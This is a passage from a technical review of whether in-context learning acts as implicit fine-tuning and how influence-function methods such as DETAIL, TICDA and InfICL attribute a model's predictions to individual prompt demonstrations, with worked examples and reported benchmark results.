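Language models learn from ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of solved regression problems. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued that demonstrations in a prompt still act like a weight update in these models. If the softmax is left out, a layer's attention to the demonstrations has the same effect as adding a matrix to the one the layer would use without them. They describe this addition as implicit fine-tuning.

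They tested the idea on two GPT models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights and six classification datasets. For each dataset, they either put up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on the same examples, one pass in the same order, changing only the weights that produce keys and values. They then compared what the two methods did to the model:

| Measure | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Comparison |
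|---|---|---|---|
| Answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | None given |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

The high figure in the first row is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because prompting was also much more accurate than fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model got 70.5% right with neither method, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. A model that is right that often would probably get most of the cases that fine-tuning corrected right, whatever the mechanism. The other two rows are better tests of the mechanism, and the similarity in them is low but clearly above zero.

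Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found that even the low similarity was weak evidence of a hidden weight update. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before measuring how it changed. Deutch and colleagues showed that this rescaling alone can give two unrelated random changes a cosine similarity of 0.25, because part of the original output remains in both differences. Without the rescaling, the smaller model's average similarity fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

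They also repeated the comparison on a model with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt. Over five datasets, the cosine similarity between the changes in attention output averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model. Because the similarity was just as high without in-context learning, it is not evidence about how in-context learning works. The result was less clear for changes in attention patterns, where the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15.

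Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes a prompt, the change in each layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning it also depends on later layers, because the gradient travels back through them. They tested a version of fine-tuning that updates each layer using that layer's own early prediction of the next word, so no gradient travels back from later layers. This raised the average cosine from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention patterns, but they could not rule out that this version's larger updates caused the increase.

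Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of prompting and fine-tuning rather than the internal changes. They prompted LLaMA-7B with one to eight demonstrations from each of four datasets, and separately fine-tuned it on the same examples. In some tests they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only one matrix in a middle or late layer, where earlier work suggested there might be a small internal model. On a news dataset, they compared the ten most probable next tokens. Fine-tuning and prompting had fewer of these in common than two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples was also much less accurate than prompting, at 36% to 49% across the four datasets. It took 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, which was comparable to prompting with a few.

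The two also differ in that the order of examples matters in a prompt but not in gradient descent on the average loss. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes one example at a time, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. Shen and colleagues had tested such versions, and prompting was still considerably more sensitive to order.

Shen and colleagues also note that the weights in the derivation are sparse. In a model with LLaMA's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is a weaker objection, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of these matrices need to match the derivation, and many dense matrices have the same products.

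These results make it unlikely that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning that same model. They are weaker evidence against a small model hidden in the activations. Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the examples, whereas the theory describes a few steps, and they acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for an internal model. Deutch and colleagues separate the two ideas and argue only against the stronger one. But nobody in this debate has identified the internal model in a pretrained language model, which an influence function would require.

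### Rewriting a context as a weight change

Dherin and colleagues avoid the search by starting from an equation that holds for any transformer. In each block of a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to an MLP layer, which first multiplies it by a matrix W. Write a for the attention output at the query when the full context is present, and a₀ for the output when part of the context, such as one demonstration, is missing. The aim is to find a change ΔW that makes up for the missing part:

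(W + ΔW) a₀ = W a

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest is

ΔW = W (a − a₀) a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

where ‖a₀‖² is the squared length of a₀. This is a column of numbers times a row, which makes it a matrix of rank 1, the simplest kind of change. For example, let W be the identity matrix, a₀ = (2, 0) and a = (2, 3). Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, 1.5, in the lower left corner. Multiplying a₀ by W + ΔW gives (2, 3), just as if the demonstration were present.

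Standard transformers also need a change to one of the block's constant terms, because they add the attention output back in after the MLP. With both changes in every block, the output is the same as with the full context. Dherin and colleagues checked this on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

Later papers extend the equation to more kinds of network. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs used in the Llama and Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers positions before the last token, later blocks and layer normalisation, and tests the extension on simple regression problems.

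The equation is exact, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for attribution. Calculating ΔW requires both a and a₀, which means running the model once with the demonstration and once without it. Those two runs already give the leave-one-out effect. Dherin and colleagues compare a − a₀ to a counterfactual intervention and say that the model does not compute it in a single run.

The change, ΔW, also depends on the query. Training on an example produces one set of weights, which the model uses for every later input, while ΔW differs for each token the model processes. Goldwaser and colleagues note that their updates do not immediately yield a single update that absorbs the context for every query. Linear attention is a partial exception, because the demonstrations accumulate in a matrix that is the same for all queries. For other transformers, Dherin and colleagues tried fitting one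 fixed change to up to 100 sample queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, the fixed change worked better on new queries as the sample grew, but it remained an approximation.

Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight changes. Dherin and colleagues show that each change can be written as a step of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of changes. Suppose a single weight W goes from 1 to 3 and then to 2. With a step size of 1, the first move is gradient descent on the loss −2W and the second is gradient descent on the loss W. These losses were chosen after the fact to match the moves. Both are straight lines, so they have no minimum and their second derivative is zero. An influence function divides by the second derivative, so it can't be computed for these losses.

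The equation also holds for untrained networks and for prompts that contain no examples, so it is not by itself evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence. With linear attention and suitable weights, their steps become ordinary gradient descent on squared error, as in the derivation by von Oswald and colleagues. In a transformer trained on regression, the implicit weight changes also pointed in nearly the same direction as those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples. In both cases, the researchers already knew what the model was supposed to minimise.

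### The same prediction from different internal losses

Even if a transformer matched a learning procedure perfectly, we would not know from that alone which influence formula to use. In the original example, with A at (1, 0) and B at (0, 1), one gradient step gave w = (1, 2). Ridge regression with a penalty of ½‖w‖² gives the same weights and the same prediction of 3, which also falls to 1 when B is removed. With these inputs, the two procedures agree for any labels and any query.

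But their gradient formulas disagree. For the single step, B's contribution is 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2, which is correct. For ridge regression, the influence function uses the gradient at the fitted weights, where the small model predicts 2 for B. B's label is 4, so its gradient is −2 in the second direction. The curvature in that direction is 2 (1 from B and 1 from the penalty), so the estimated contribution is 2 / 2 = 1.

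A third possibility is exact least squares with no penalty. It fits both demonstrations perfectly with w = (2, 4), so both gradients are zero and the influence function scores both demonstrations as zero. Yet removing B lowers the prediction from 6 to 2, because the smallest weights that fit A alone are (2, 0).

| Internal procedure | Prediction | Actual contribution of B | Estimate from the matching formula |
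|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, step size 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ridge regression, penalty ½‖w‖² | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exact least squares | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The errors are large because there are only two demonstrations, and B alone determines one of the two weights. They would shrink in a long prompt where many demonstrations overlap, but short prompts are common. The results of Akyürek and colleagues also suggest that the procedure itself can change with the size of the model and the noise in the examples.

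To apply an influence function to a prompt, researchers therefore need to know which internal weights the demonstrations fit, what loss the fitting minimises and whether it reaches a minimum. In the regression experiments, they could check a proposed answer against a known task. For a pretrained language model, they have to assume an internal loss, as *DETAIL* does to use influence functions on demonstrations. The resulting scores may still be useful, but the theory does not guarantee that, so they have to be compared with the effect of removing a demonstration and running the model again.

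## How can an influence function be rebuilt for a frozen model?

An influence function needs weights that depend on the demonstrations, but a frozen model's weights stay fixed. *DETAIL* and TICDA, the method of Benihaddadene and colleagues, both add a ridge regression to supply such weights. They run the model once on the complete prompt, save one hidden state for each demonstration, and fit the regression to predict the demonstrations' labels from these hidden states. The regression is a surrogate, a small model that imitates part of the large one. Its weights would change if a demonstration were missing, so the influence formula applies to it.

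*DETAIL* justifies the regression with the theory that transformers carry out gradient descent on a small internal model. Benihaddadene and colleagues treat the regression as an approximation, which is useful if its scores match the effects of removing demonstrations.

### The regression and its scores

Write each label yⱼ as a list of numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and write mⱼ for the hidden state of demonstration *j*. In TICDA, the regression weights B minimise

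J(B) = ½ Σⱼ ‖Bᵀmⱼ − yⱼ‖² + (λ/2) ‖B‖²

The first term is the squared error on the labels, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The solution is

B̂ = H⁻¹ Σⱼ mⱼyⱼᵀ, where H = Σⱼ mⱼmⱼᵀ + λI

Here H is the Hessian of the regression, not of the language model. It has one row per hidden-state entry, or 512 for TabICL, so a computer can invert it exactly. The objective is convex and B̂ is its only minimum, so the regression meets the conditions that neural networks violate.

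If rⱼ = B̂ᵀmⱼ − yⱼ is the regression's error on demonstration *j*, the influence of demonstration *i* on query *q* is

(m_qᵀ H⁻¹ mᵢ) × (r_q · rᵢ)

The first factor measures how similar the two hidden states are, after a correction for directions that many demonstrations share. The second is positive if the regression misses both labels in the same direction. The formula has no 1/n because J sums the errors instead of averaging them.

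A demonstration's self-influence is its influence when it is also used as the query. It equals hᵢ‖rᵢ‖², where hᵢ = mᵢᵀH⁻¹mᵢ is the demonstration's leverage. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the regression's prediction for a demonstration depends on that demonstration's own label. Self-influence is high when the other demonstrations do not support the label, so it is useful for finding labeling mistakes.

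### Four demonstrations by hand

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, equal to 1 for all four demonstrations. Their labels are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the penalty λ is 1. Then H is 4 + 1 = 5, the products of the hidden states and labels sum to 2, and the fitted weight is 2/5 = 0.4.

The regression predicts 0.4 for every demonstration. Its error is −0.6 on the three good examples and 1.4 on the odd one. Every demonstration has a leverage of 1/5 = 0.2, so the self-influence is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 for each good example and 0.2 × 1.96 = 0.392 for the odd one.

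For a query with hidden value 1 and correct label 1, the error is also −0.6. Each good example has an influence of 0.2 × (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.072. The odd example has an influence of 0.2 × (−0.6) × 1.4 = −0.168, so it counts as harmful under the formula.

Refitting the regression without an example gives that example's exact effect. Without the odd example, the weight rises to 3/4 and the loss on the query falls from 0.180 to 0.031. Without one of the good examples, the weight drops to 1/4 and the loss rises to 0.281.

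| Demonstration | Self-influence | Influence on the query | Exact effect of removal on the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good example | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.101 |
| The odd example | 0.392 | −0.168 | −0.149 |

The signs and the order are right, but the sizes are off by 13% to 29%. These are also effects on the regression, and the large model may not respond in the same way.

### How DETAIL reads a prompt

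A demonstration in a prompt has many tokens, and each has a hidden state at every layer. DETAIL uses only one of these hidden states, from a middle layer at the last token before the label. In the film-review prompt from the first section, that token is the colon after "Label".

The choice draws on *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), which found that the label words of demonstrations collect information from the text before them in the early layers, and that later layers use this information for the final prediction. DETAIL reads the hidden state at the token just before the label, so that the state does not already contain the answer. In tests, reading the label token itself also worked, and later layers gave consistently good results.

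The query's hidden state also comes from the last token before the answer. Because a hidden state depends on everything earlier in the prompt, reordering the demonstrations can change their scores.

DETAIL computes a demonstration's self-influence by using its original hidden state on both sides of the formula. It does not copy the demonstration to the end of the prompt and treat it as the query, because the copy would have a different hidden state and each demonstration would need another run of the model.

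A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries. DETAIL can shorten it to 1,000 entries by random projection, the same technique that shortens gradients, which makes the calculation about ten times faster. Going below 1,000 entries saved little more time and made the scores worse at finding wrong labels.

### How TICDA reads a table

TICDA takes TabICL's hidden states from before the layers that do the in-context learning. For TabDPT, another tabular model, it takes them after 16 of the 32 layers. Random projection matters less here. Using it to cut TabICL's hidden states from 512 to 102 entries left the quality of the self-influence scores unchanged and saved only a fraction of a second.

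| | DETAIL | TICDA |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Language models | Tabular models |
| Demonstrations in the main tests | 20 | Up to 4,096 |
| Entries in a hidden state | 4,096 for a 7B model, or 1,000 after projection | 512 for TabICL |
| Penalty λ | 1 for removing demonstrations, 10⁻⁹ for finding wrong labels | 10 |
| Loss assigned to one demonstration | Squared error plus the whole penalty | Squared error |

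The difference in the last row of the table changes what DETAIL's score estimates. The regression has one penalty for all the demonstrations together, but DETAIL includes the whole penalty in each demonstration's loss. Benihaddadene and colleagues show that its score therefore estimates the effect of removing both the demonstration and the penalty. In the formula, including the penalty in each loss adds λB̂ to the gradient of every demonstration and of the query.

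With a penalty of 1, the scores for the four demonstrations are still correct. The gradients become −0.2 for the good examples and the query, and 1.8 for the odd example, so the influence on the query is 0.008 for each good example and −0.072 for the odd one. With a penalty of 10, DETAIL's formula would give 0.023 for each good example and 0.105 for the odd one, making the odd example appear the most helpful of the four. TICDA's formula would give 0.052 and −0.070. Real hidden states are much longer vectors, so the penalty at which the ranking goes wrong will differ, but DETAIL's scores depend on a setting for which *DETAIL* offers only rules of thumb.

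### Choosing demonstrations for language models

The experiments in *DETAIL* mainly used Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-13B, with four datasets. The task in Subj is to classify sentences as subjective or objective. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain positive and negative film reviews, and AG News contains news items on four topics.

One test was whether the scores could explain the answer to a known query. If they could, removing the 10 highest-scoring of 20 demonstrations should leave accuracy lower than removing the 10 lowest-scoring. With Llama-2-13B on AG News, accuracy was 26% after removing the highest-scoring, 60% after removing the lowest-scoring and 50% after removing 10 at random. On Subj, the figures were 57%, 70% and 57.5%, so removing the highest-scoring demonstrations had about the same effect as removing random ones.

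A harder test was to choose demonstrations for queries the method had not seen. This test added up each demonstration's influence on 20 validation examples, removed the 10 demonstrations with the lowest totals, and measured accuracy on 120 other queries. The table also shows results when the regression used vectors from a separate text encoder instead of the model's own hidden states, and when GPT-3.5 received demonstrations chosen with scores from Vicuna-7B.

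| Dataset | Random removal | DETAIL | DETAIL with text-encoder vectors | GPT-3.5, random removal | GPT-3.5, DETAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 0.654 | 0.747 | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.842 |
| SST-2 | 0.469 | 0.607 | 0.475 | 0.618 | 0.812 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.457 | 0.555 | 0.510 | 0.420 | 0.690 |
| AG News | 0.379 | 0.412 | 0.408 | 0.447 | 0.515 |

DETAIL beat random removal on every dataset, although the gains on AG News were small enough to be due to chance. On all four datasets, it also beat the method of Vinay M.S. and colleagues, which computes influence on a small classifier. DETAIL took 5 to 10 seconds per set of demonstrations.

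The scores are useful for choosing demonstrations, but it is less clear that they describe how the model uses them. On AG News, vectors from an unrelated text encoder worked about as well as the model's own hidden states, and on Rotten Tomatoes they gave about half as much improvement over random removal. DETAIL's average advantage over random removal was also larger for GPT-3.5 than for the models whose hidden states were available. If scores from one model work this well on another, they may largely measure whether a demonstration is a good example of the task, which is a property of the data rather than the model. However, using the model's own hidden states did make a large difference on Subj and SST-2.

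DETAIL was also good at finding wrong labels. In sets of 20 demonstrations with 4 wrong labels, checking the demonstrations in order of self-influence, highest first, found the mistakes much faster than checking them in order of leave-one-out effect, which did little better than chance. Self-influence worked better because it measures how far a label disagrees with the rest, not because it estimates the leave-one-out effect more accurately.

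None of these tests compared the scores for individual demonstrations with their leave-one-out effects.

### Matching removal in tabular models

Benihaddadene and colleagues made that comparison on 38 datasets, with up to 4,096 rows in the context. To measure what they call faithfulness, they removed one row at a time, reran the model, and computed the rank correlation between the actual effects and the scores. They also mislabelled 20% of the rows and measured how often a mislabelled row ranked above a correctly labelled one. A random ranking would score 0.5.

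| Model | Measure | TICDA | DETAIL | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDPT | Faithfulness | 0.79 | −0.06 | – |
| TabDPT | Finding wrong labels | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| TabICL | Faithfulness | 0.67 | −0.11 | – |
| TabICL | Finding wrong labels | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.80 |

TICDA took two to three seconds, which is hundreds of times faster than removing each row in turn. A method based on Shapley values was more faithful than TICDA on TabDPT (0.91) and about as faithful on TabICL (0.65), but far slower.

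The 0.67 for TabICL comes from self-influence. When Benihaddadene and colleagues ranked the rows by their influence on queries instead, faithfulness fell to 0.33. That is a serious limitation, because explaining a particular answer requires a row's influence on that query, and self-influence is the same for every query.

DETAIL's poor results also call for caution. Benihaddadene and colleagues ran it with a penalty of 10 and say this follows the original paper, but *DETAIL* used a penalty of 1 for removing demonstrations from language model prompts and 10⁻⁹ for finding wrong labels. The method's scores are sensitive to the penalty, and it was designed for short prompts, so the comparison shows little more than that this version fails on large tables.

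TICDA also helped clean up a context. With 40% of the labels wrong, removing the lowest-scoring rows raised accuracy until about 40% to 45% of the rows were gone. Scores computed on TabICL also worked for other models. With half the rows removed, TabPFN-3 reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the classes) of 64.4%, compared with 59.0% for the full context and 56.6% after random removal. Removing 5% of the rows at a time and recomputing the scores after each step worked better than ranking the rows only once.

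### Does the model compute anything like a ridge regression?

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that reproduce the predictions of three tabular models from the models' internal states. They compared each rule's accuracy with the full model's on 49 datasets.

For TabICLv2, the version of TabICL that TICDA uses, a linear classifier on the hidden states scored 0.859 and the model itself 0.864. For TabPFNv2, the same kind of classifier scored only 0.617, while the model scored 0.854. Much closer to the model was a weighted vote, which scored 0.804 and in which each context row counts towards its own label in proportion to the query's attention to it in a late layer. A ridge regression on TabPFNv2's hidden states would therefore be a poor stand-in for the model, although TabPFNv2 is about as accurate as TabICLv2.

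Even for TabICLv2, the match is weaker for the hidden states TICDA uses, which come before the in-context layers. A linear classifier on those states scored 0.812. The surrogate leaves out the 12 in-context layers, which hold about 95% of the model's weights. When Biloš and colleagues forced all 12 to attend equally to every row, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, so the model depends on which rows these layers attend to. Leaving them out could be one reason why TICDA's query scores match the actual effects so poorly.

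A good match in accuracy would not be enough either. As the regression examples in the last section showed, two procedures can make the same prediction and still respond differently when a demonstration is removed. Checking this requires actually removing demonstrations, and for language models *DETAIL* reports removals only for groups of demonstrations.

### From 4,096 demonstrations to ten

Both methods save the hidden states once and assume that removing a demonstration does not change them. Without this assumption, the methods would have to run the model again for every demonstration, and could then measure the loss directly instead of using a surrogate.

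In the hand-worked example, removing the odd demonstration raises the regression weight to 0.75. If the query's hidden value stays at 1, the loss on the query falls by 0.149. If the removal also lowers the hidden value to 0.8, the prediction is 0.6 and the loss falls by only 0.100.

The assumption is plausible for large tables. Removing one row changes TabICL's hidden states by about 0.5% with 4,096 rows and 2.9% with 512, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. Extending the trend to ten rows would give about 150%. This extrapolation is too far from the data to be reliable, but it gives no reason to expect a small change.

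In a language model, the effect of one demonstration seems to depend on the others. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied Gemma-2 2B on five simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, with 3 or 10 demonstrations. They blocked the flow of information between demonstrations, so that the model had to process each one separately before combining them. On three tasks, the model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy. On the other two, capitalising words and naming capitals, it kept less than 60%. Restoring some of the links between demonstrations brought accuracy with 10 demonstrations back to at least 90% of normal on every task.

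In some tasks, a demonstration's hidden state contains information from earlier demonstrations that the model needs. If the first of ten demonstrations is removed, the hidden states of the other nine lose the information from it, but a surrogate with fixed hidden states counts only the loss of the first demonstration's own term in the regression. DETAIL has this problem with labels, because each hidden state excludes the demonstration's own label but can include the labels of all earlier ones. A wrong label near the start of the prompt can therefore affect every later hidden state.

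*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding demonstrations changes the geometry of a model's hidden states rather than just shifting them all along existing directions. If so, regression weights fitted to the full prompt might be wrong for a shorter one.

However, the size of the change in hidden states is only a rough guide to its effect on the scores. A small change in the wrong direction might alter the ranking of demonstrations more than a larger change in another direction. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found that neutral padding also changes hidden states substantially, though it contains no information about the task. Benihaddadene and colleagues describe a direct test that involves removing a demonstration, recomputing the hidden states, refitting the regression and comparing the result with the fixed version.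 They report how much the hidden states change, but not how much the scores do.

### More dimensions than demonstrations

Short prompts cause a second problem, which would remain even if the hidden states never changed. The average leverage is below the number of entries in a hidden state divided by the number of demonstrations. With 512 entries and 4,096 rows, this limit is 0.125, and the influence formula is fairly accurate. The formula can be badly wrong with 1,000 entries and 20 demonstrations, because leverages can then be close to 1.

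If a demonstration has a direction of the hidden space to itself, with a hidden value of 1 and a label of 1, a regression with a penalty of 0.01 fits it almost perfectly, with a weight of 0.990 and an error of −0.0099. Its self-influence, which estimates how much the loss on its label would rise without it, is about 0.0001. The actual rise would be 0.5, about 5,000 times the estimate, because the weight would fall to zero.

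There is a simple remedy, because the exact effect of a removal from a ridge regression also has a formula. Writing a for m_qᵀH⁻¹mᵢ, it is

a (r_q · rᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ) + a² ‖rᵢ‖² / (2(1 − hᵢ)²)

This uses only quantities already computed for the influence score, so it takes almost no extra time. In the hand-worked example, it gives the exact effects, 0.101 and −0.149. If the surrogate is a ridge regression with fixed hidden states, there is little reason to use the influence approximation for a short prompt.

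The exact formula would not make the surrogate more like the model. With 20 demonstrations and 1,000 dimensions, a regression with a tiny penalty can fit almost any set of labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the regression resembles the model.

### Labels without meaning

*DETAIL* labelled each class in its experiments with an arbitrary letter from A to E instead of a word like "positive" or "negative", so that the model had to learn the pairing from the demonstrations and could not rely on what it already knew. This is a reasonable way to study learning from a prompt, but it favours a method that assumes such learning takes place. It also made the tasks hard, since accuracy on the two sets of film reviews after random removal was below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

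With ordinary labels, models may hardly use the pairing. In the experiment described in the first section, from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), random labels barely lowered accuracy. The surrogate treats letters and ordinary labels the same way, because it turns both "A" and "positive" into the same list of ones and zeros. If one film review in a prompt had the wrong label, its self-influence would probably be high in both cases. The mistake could mislead the model if the labels were letters, but with "positive" and "negative" the model might get the query right anyway, and removing the review would change little.

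DETAIL could therefore still find the mislabelled review, but its score would be a poor explanation of the model's answer. TICDA's tests don't resolve this because they use a tabular model, which has no comparable knowledge of what a label means and has to learn the classes from the rows.

### Using gradients of the input

Gradients can also be used without a surrogate. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) differentiates the model's output with respect to the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents its tokens before the first layer, instead of the model's weights. This matches how a demonstration affects the output, which is through the context.

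Write φ(S) for the embedding of a prompt with the set of demonstrations S, followed by the query. The method runs the model on one reference prompt, S₀, and computes the gradient of the output there. It then estimates the output for any other set as

f(φ(S)) ≈ f(φ(S₀)) + ∇f(φ(S₀)) · (φ(S) − φ(S₀))

The method estimates the loss for many random sets of demonstrations, all the same size. A demonstration's score is the average estimated loss over the sets that contain it, so lower scores are better. Computing the outputs and gradients for the reference prompts is the slow part. After that, each set takes only a dot product. Zhang and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 37.7 times over running the model on every set. On three sentiment datasets and three mathematics datasets, the demonstrations they selected beat the strongest earlier method by 11% on average.

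Zhang and colleagues tested the approximation on prompts with 50 film reviews, using models with up to 34 billion weights, and report errors mostly below 1%. But that figure is the square of the relative error, so 1% corresponds to an error of about 10% of the output. Swapping one review out of 50 could easily change the output by less than that. Averaging over many sets will cancel some of the error, and the selected prompts did work better. However, the researchers checked the estimated outputs for whole prompts, not the estimated effects of single demonstrations. A demonstration's average effect over random sets is also not the same as its effect in the particular prompt a user wrote.

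## Do influence in training and influence in a prompt agree?

Training on an example changes a model's weights, while putting the example in a prompt changes only the model's input, so the two effects need not match. One effect might still predict the other. If so, developers could use training influence to choose demonstrations for a prompt. They could also estimate training influence by prompting, which doesn't require gradients or access to the model's weights.

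### Demonstrations chosen by training influence

InfICL, a method by Vinay M.S. and colleagues, computes influence on a small classifier rather than on the language model itself. It runs each candidate example through Llama-2-7B to get an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that describes the text, and trains the classifier to predict labels from these embeddings. It then uses LiSSA to estimate how much each candidate lowers the classifier's loss on a validation set. The highest-scoring candidates, in equal numbers from each class, go into the prompt of a second language model.

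The three test tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one text follows from another (RTE), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-70B with 16 demonstrations and for the small classifier alone.

| Task | Random demonstrations | Demonstrations most similar to the query | InfICL | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 77.3% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
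| RTE | 86.0% | 83.4% | 88.0% | 57.8% |
| SST-2 | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

Across four language models, InfICL was significantly more accurate than random or similarity-based selection in 20 of 24 comparisons. The RTE result is odd, though, because the classifier was right only 57.8% of the time on a task with two equally common answers. Its influence scores can hardly reflect what makes a good example of the task. They may instead have helped by making the prompt more varied, since Vinay M.S. and colleagues expect examples with few close neighbours to have high influence.

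Another InfICL experiment compared candidates from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, using CoLA and Llama-2-7B. With 32 demonstrations, accuracy was 73.0% for the top candidates, 71.8% for the middle and 64.3% for the bottom. The ranking clearly identified bad demonstrations but was less good at picking out the best ones, since the gap between top and middle was smaller than the variation between runs. With eight demonstrations, even the bottom candidates did slightly better than random ones (71.5% against 70.4%), possibly because InfICL balances the classes.

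InfICL also did better than Nguyen and Wong's method in 8 of 10 comparisons. Their method measures influence by running many prompts with and without each example, and in one case it took 3.5 hours where InfICL took 10 minutes. However, four of the eight better results came from OPT-6.7B on CoLA, where InfICL scored 65% to 69%. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are grammatical, so always answering "grammatical" would have done as well.

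Vinay M.S. and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a theory connecting the two kinds of influence. They argue that examples with a large influence on the classifier should also have a large influence on the language model's training. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the same examples work well in a prompt.

InfICL did worse when other researchers tested it. In *DETAIL*, the demonstrations it chose gave 55.6% accuracy on the Subj dataset, about ten points below randomly chosen ones. On the other three datasets, it was within about four points of random. This setting was harder for InfICL because it had only 20 demonstrations to choose from, compared with thousands in its original tests.

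### A pool of mixed tasks

Sometimes the available examples come mostly from other tasks. Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, built a pool with three examples from each of 28 tasks and tested models on 12 tasks. To choose *k* demonstrations for a question, their best method first picks the 2*k* examples whose wording is closest to the question's, as measured by BERTScore. It then keeps the *k* with the highest influence, calculated with DataInf on RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the pool.

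This raised average accuracy over BERTScore alone by 0.56 percentage points with three demonstrations and 1.52 with five. Influence alone did slightly worse than random selection with three demonstrations (70.6% against 71.1%) but better with five (70.2% against 66.4%), which was tested on only one model.

These gains are small and uneven. For Llama-2-13B with three demonstrations, accuracy on abstract algebra rose from 58% to 72%, which accounts for most of that model's average gain over all 12 tasks. The influence formula uses the loss on the question's correct answer, which a user would not know. If the experiments used the correct answers, part of the gain may come from them.

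Influence may have helped on one algebra question, which was to find the product of two pairs of numbers under unusual rules of arithmetic. BERTScore chose two sets of statements about abstract algebra and a question about inserting a tube into a patient as examples. The combined method kept one of the algebra examples and added a number pattern and a date calculation. The model answered correctly with the combined method's examples, perhaps because they also involved applying a rule step by step, but this is a single hand-picked case.

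### Wrong labels in the pool

Askari and colleagues also reversed 20% of the labels in four binary classification datasets. Influence scores were good at finding these errors. Of the 100 most suspicious examples in each dataset, between 54 and 96 had wrong labels, depending on the dataset and the method.

However, removing suspicious examples did not improve the prompts. When Askari and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the pool and chose demonstrations by similarity, average accuracy was 72.9% to 73.8%, compared with 72.8% to 73.7% after removing 10% at random and just over 74% after removing nothing. Wrong labels can do a lot of harm in training but may matter little in a prompt, as Min and colleagues found with random labels. The test is incomplete because removing 10% of the pool can eliminate at most half of the wrong labels.

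Averaging the influence and similarity scores worked better, with an accuracy of 76.5% to 77.4%. But the results depended on the weight given to influence. On a dataset of paraphrases, changing that weight lowered one version's accuracy from 73.3% to 56.6%.

### Scoring training data by prompting

In-context probing works in the other direction, using a prompt to judge a training example. Jiao, Gao and Xiong (2024), in *In-Context Probing Approximates Influence Function for Data Valuation*, place a training example *z* before each of a set of test questions and check whether the correct answer becomes more probable:

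score(z) = share of test questions for which log p(answer | z, question) > log p(answer | question)

If *z* helps with 85 of 100 questions, its score is 0.85. The score ignores the size of each effect, so slight help on 85 questions outweighs serious harm on the other 15.

The argument that this approximates influence has two steps:

1. The dot product of two gradients approximates the effect of a small training step on *z*, as in TracIn.
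2. Placing *z* in the prompt has about the same effect as taking that training step.

The second step relies on the theory that transformers perform gradient descent as they read a prompt, but there is little evidence for this in pretrained language models. The step also fails in the earlier hospital rota example, where the line about Monday helped in the prompt but did harm in training.

The first experiment used Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, as training data and 100 instructions from the same set as test questions. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, the rank correlation between the prompt scores and the gradient dot products was 0.73. The dot products had a correlation of 0.91 with EK-FAC influence scores, so leaving out the curvature made little difference here.

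The published version has a more cautious title, *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*. In it, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) call the second step a hypothesis instead of a proposition, and describe prompting as a substitute for gradients only when the training and test data are similar. They made these changes because of new experiments, in which they added a second model, Llama 3.2 3B, and scored three other kinds of training text against the same kind of test instructions. The table shows the rank correlations, with Pythia-1B first and Llama second.

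| Training text | Prompt score and gradient score | Prompt score and one real training step | One real training step and gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Short questions | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
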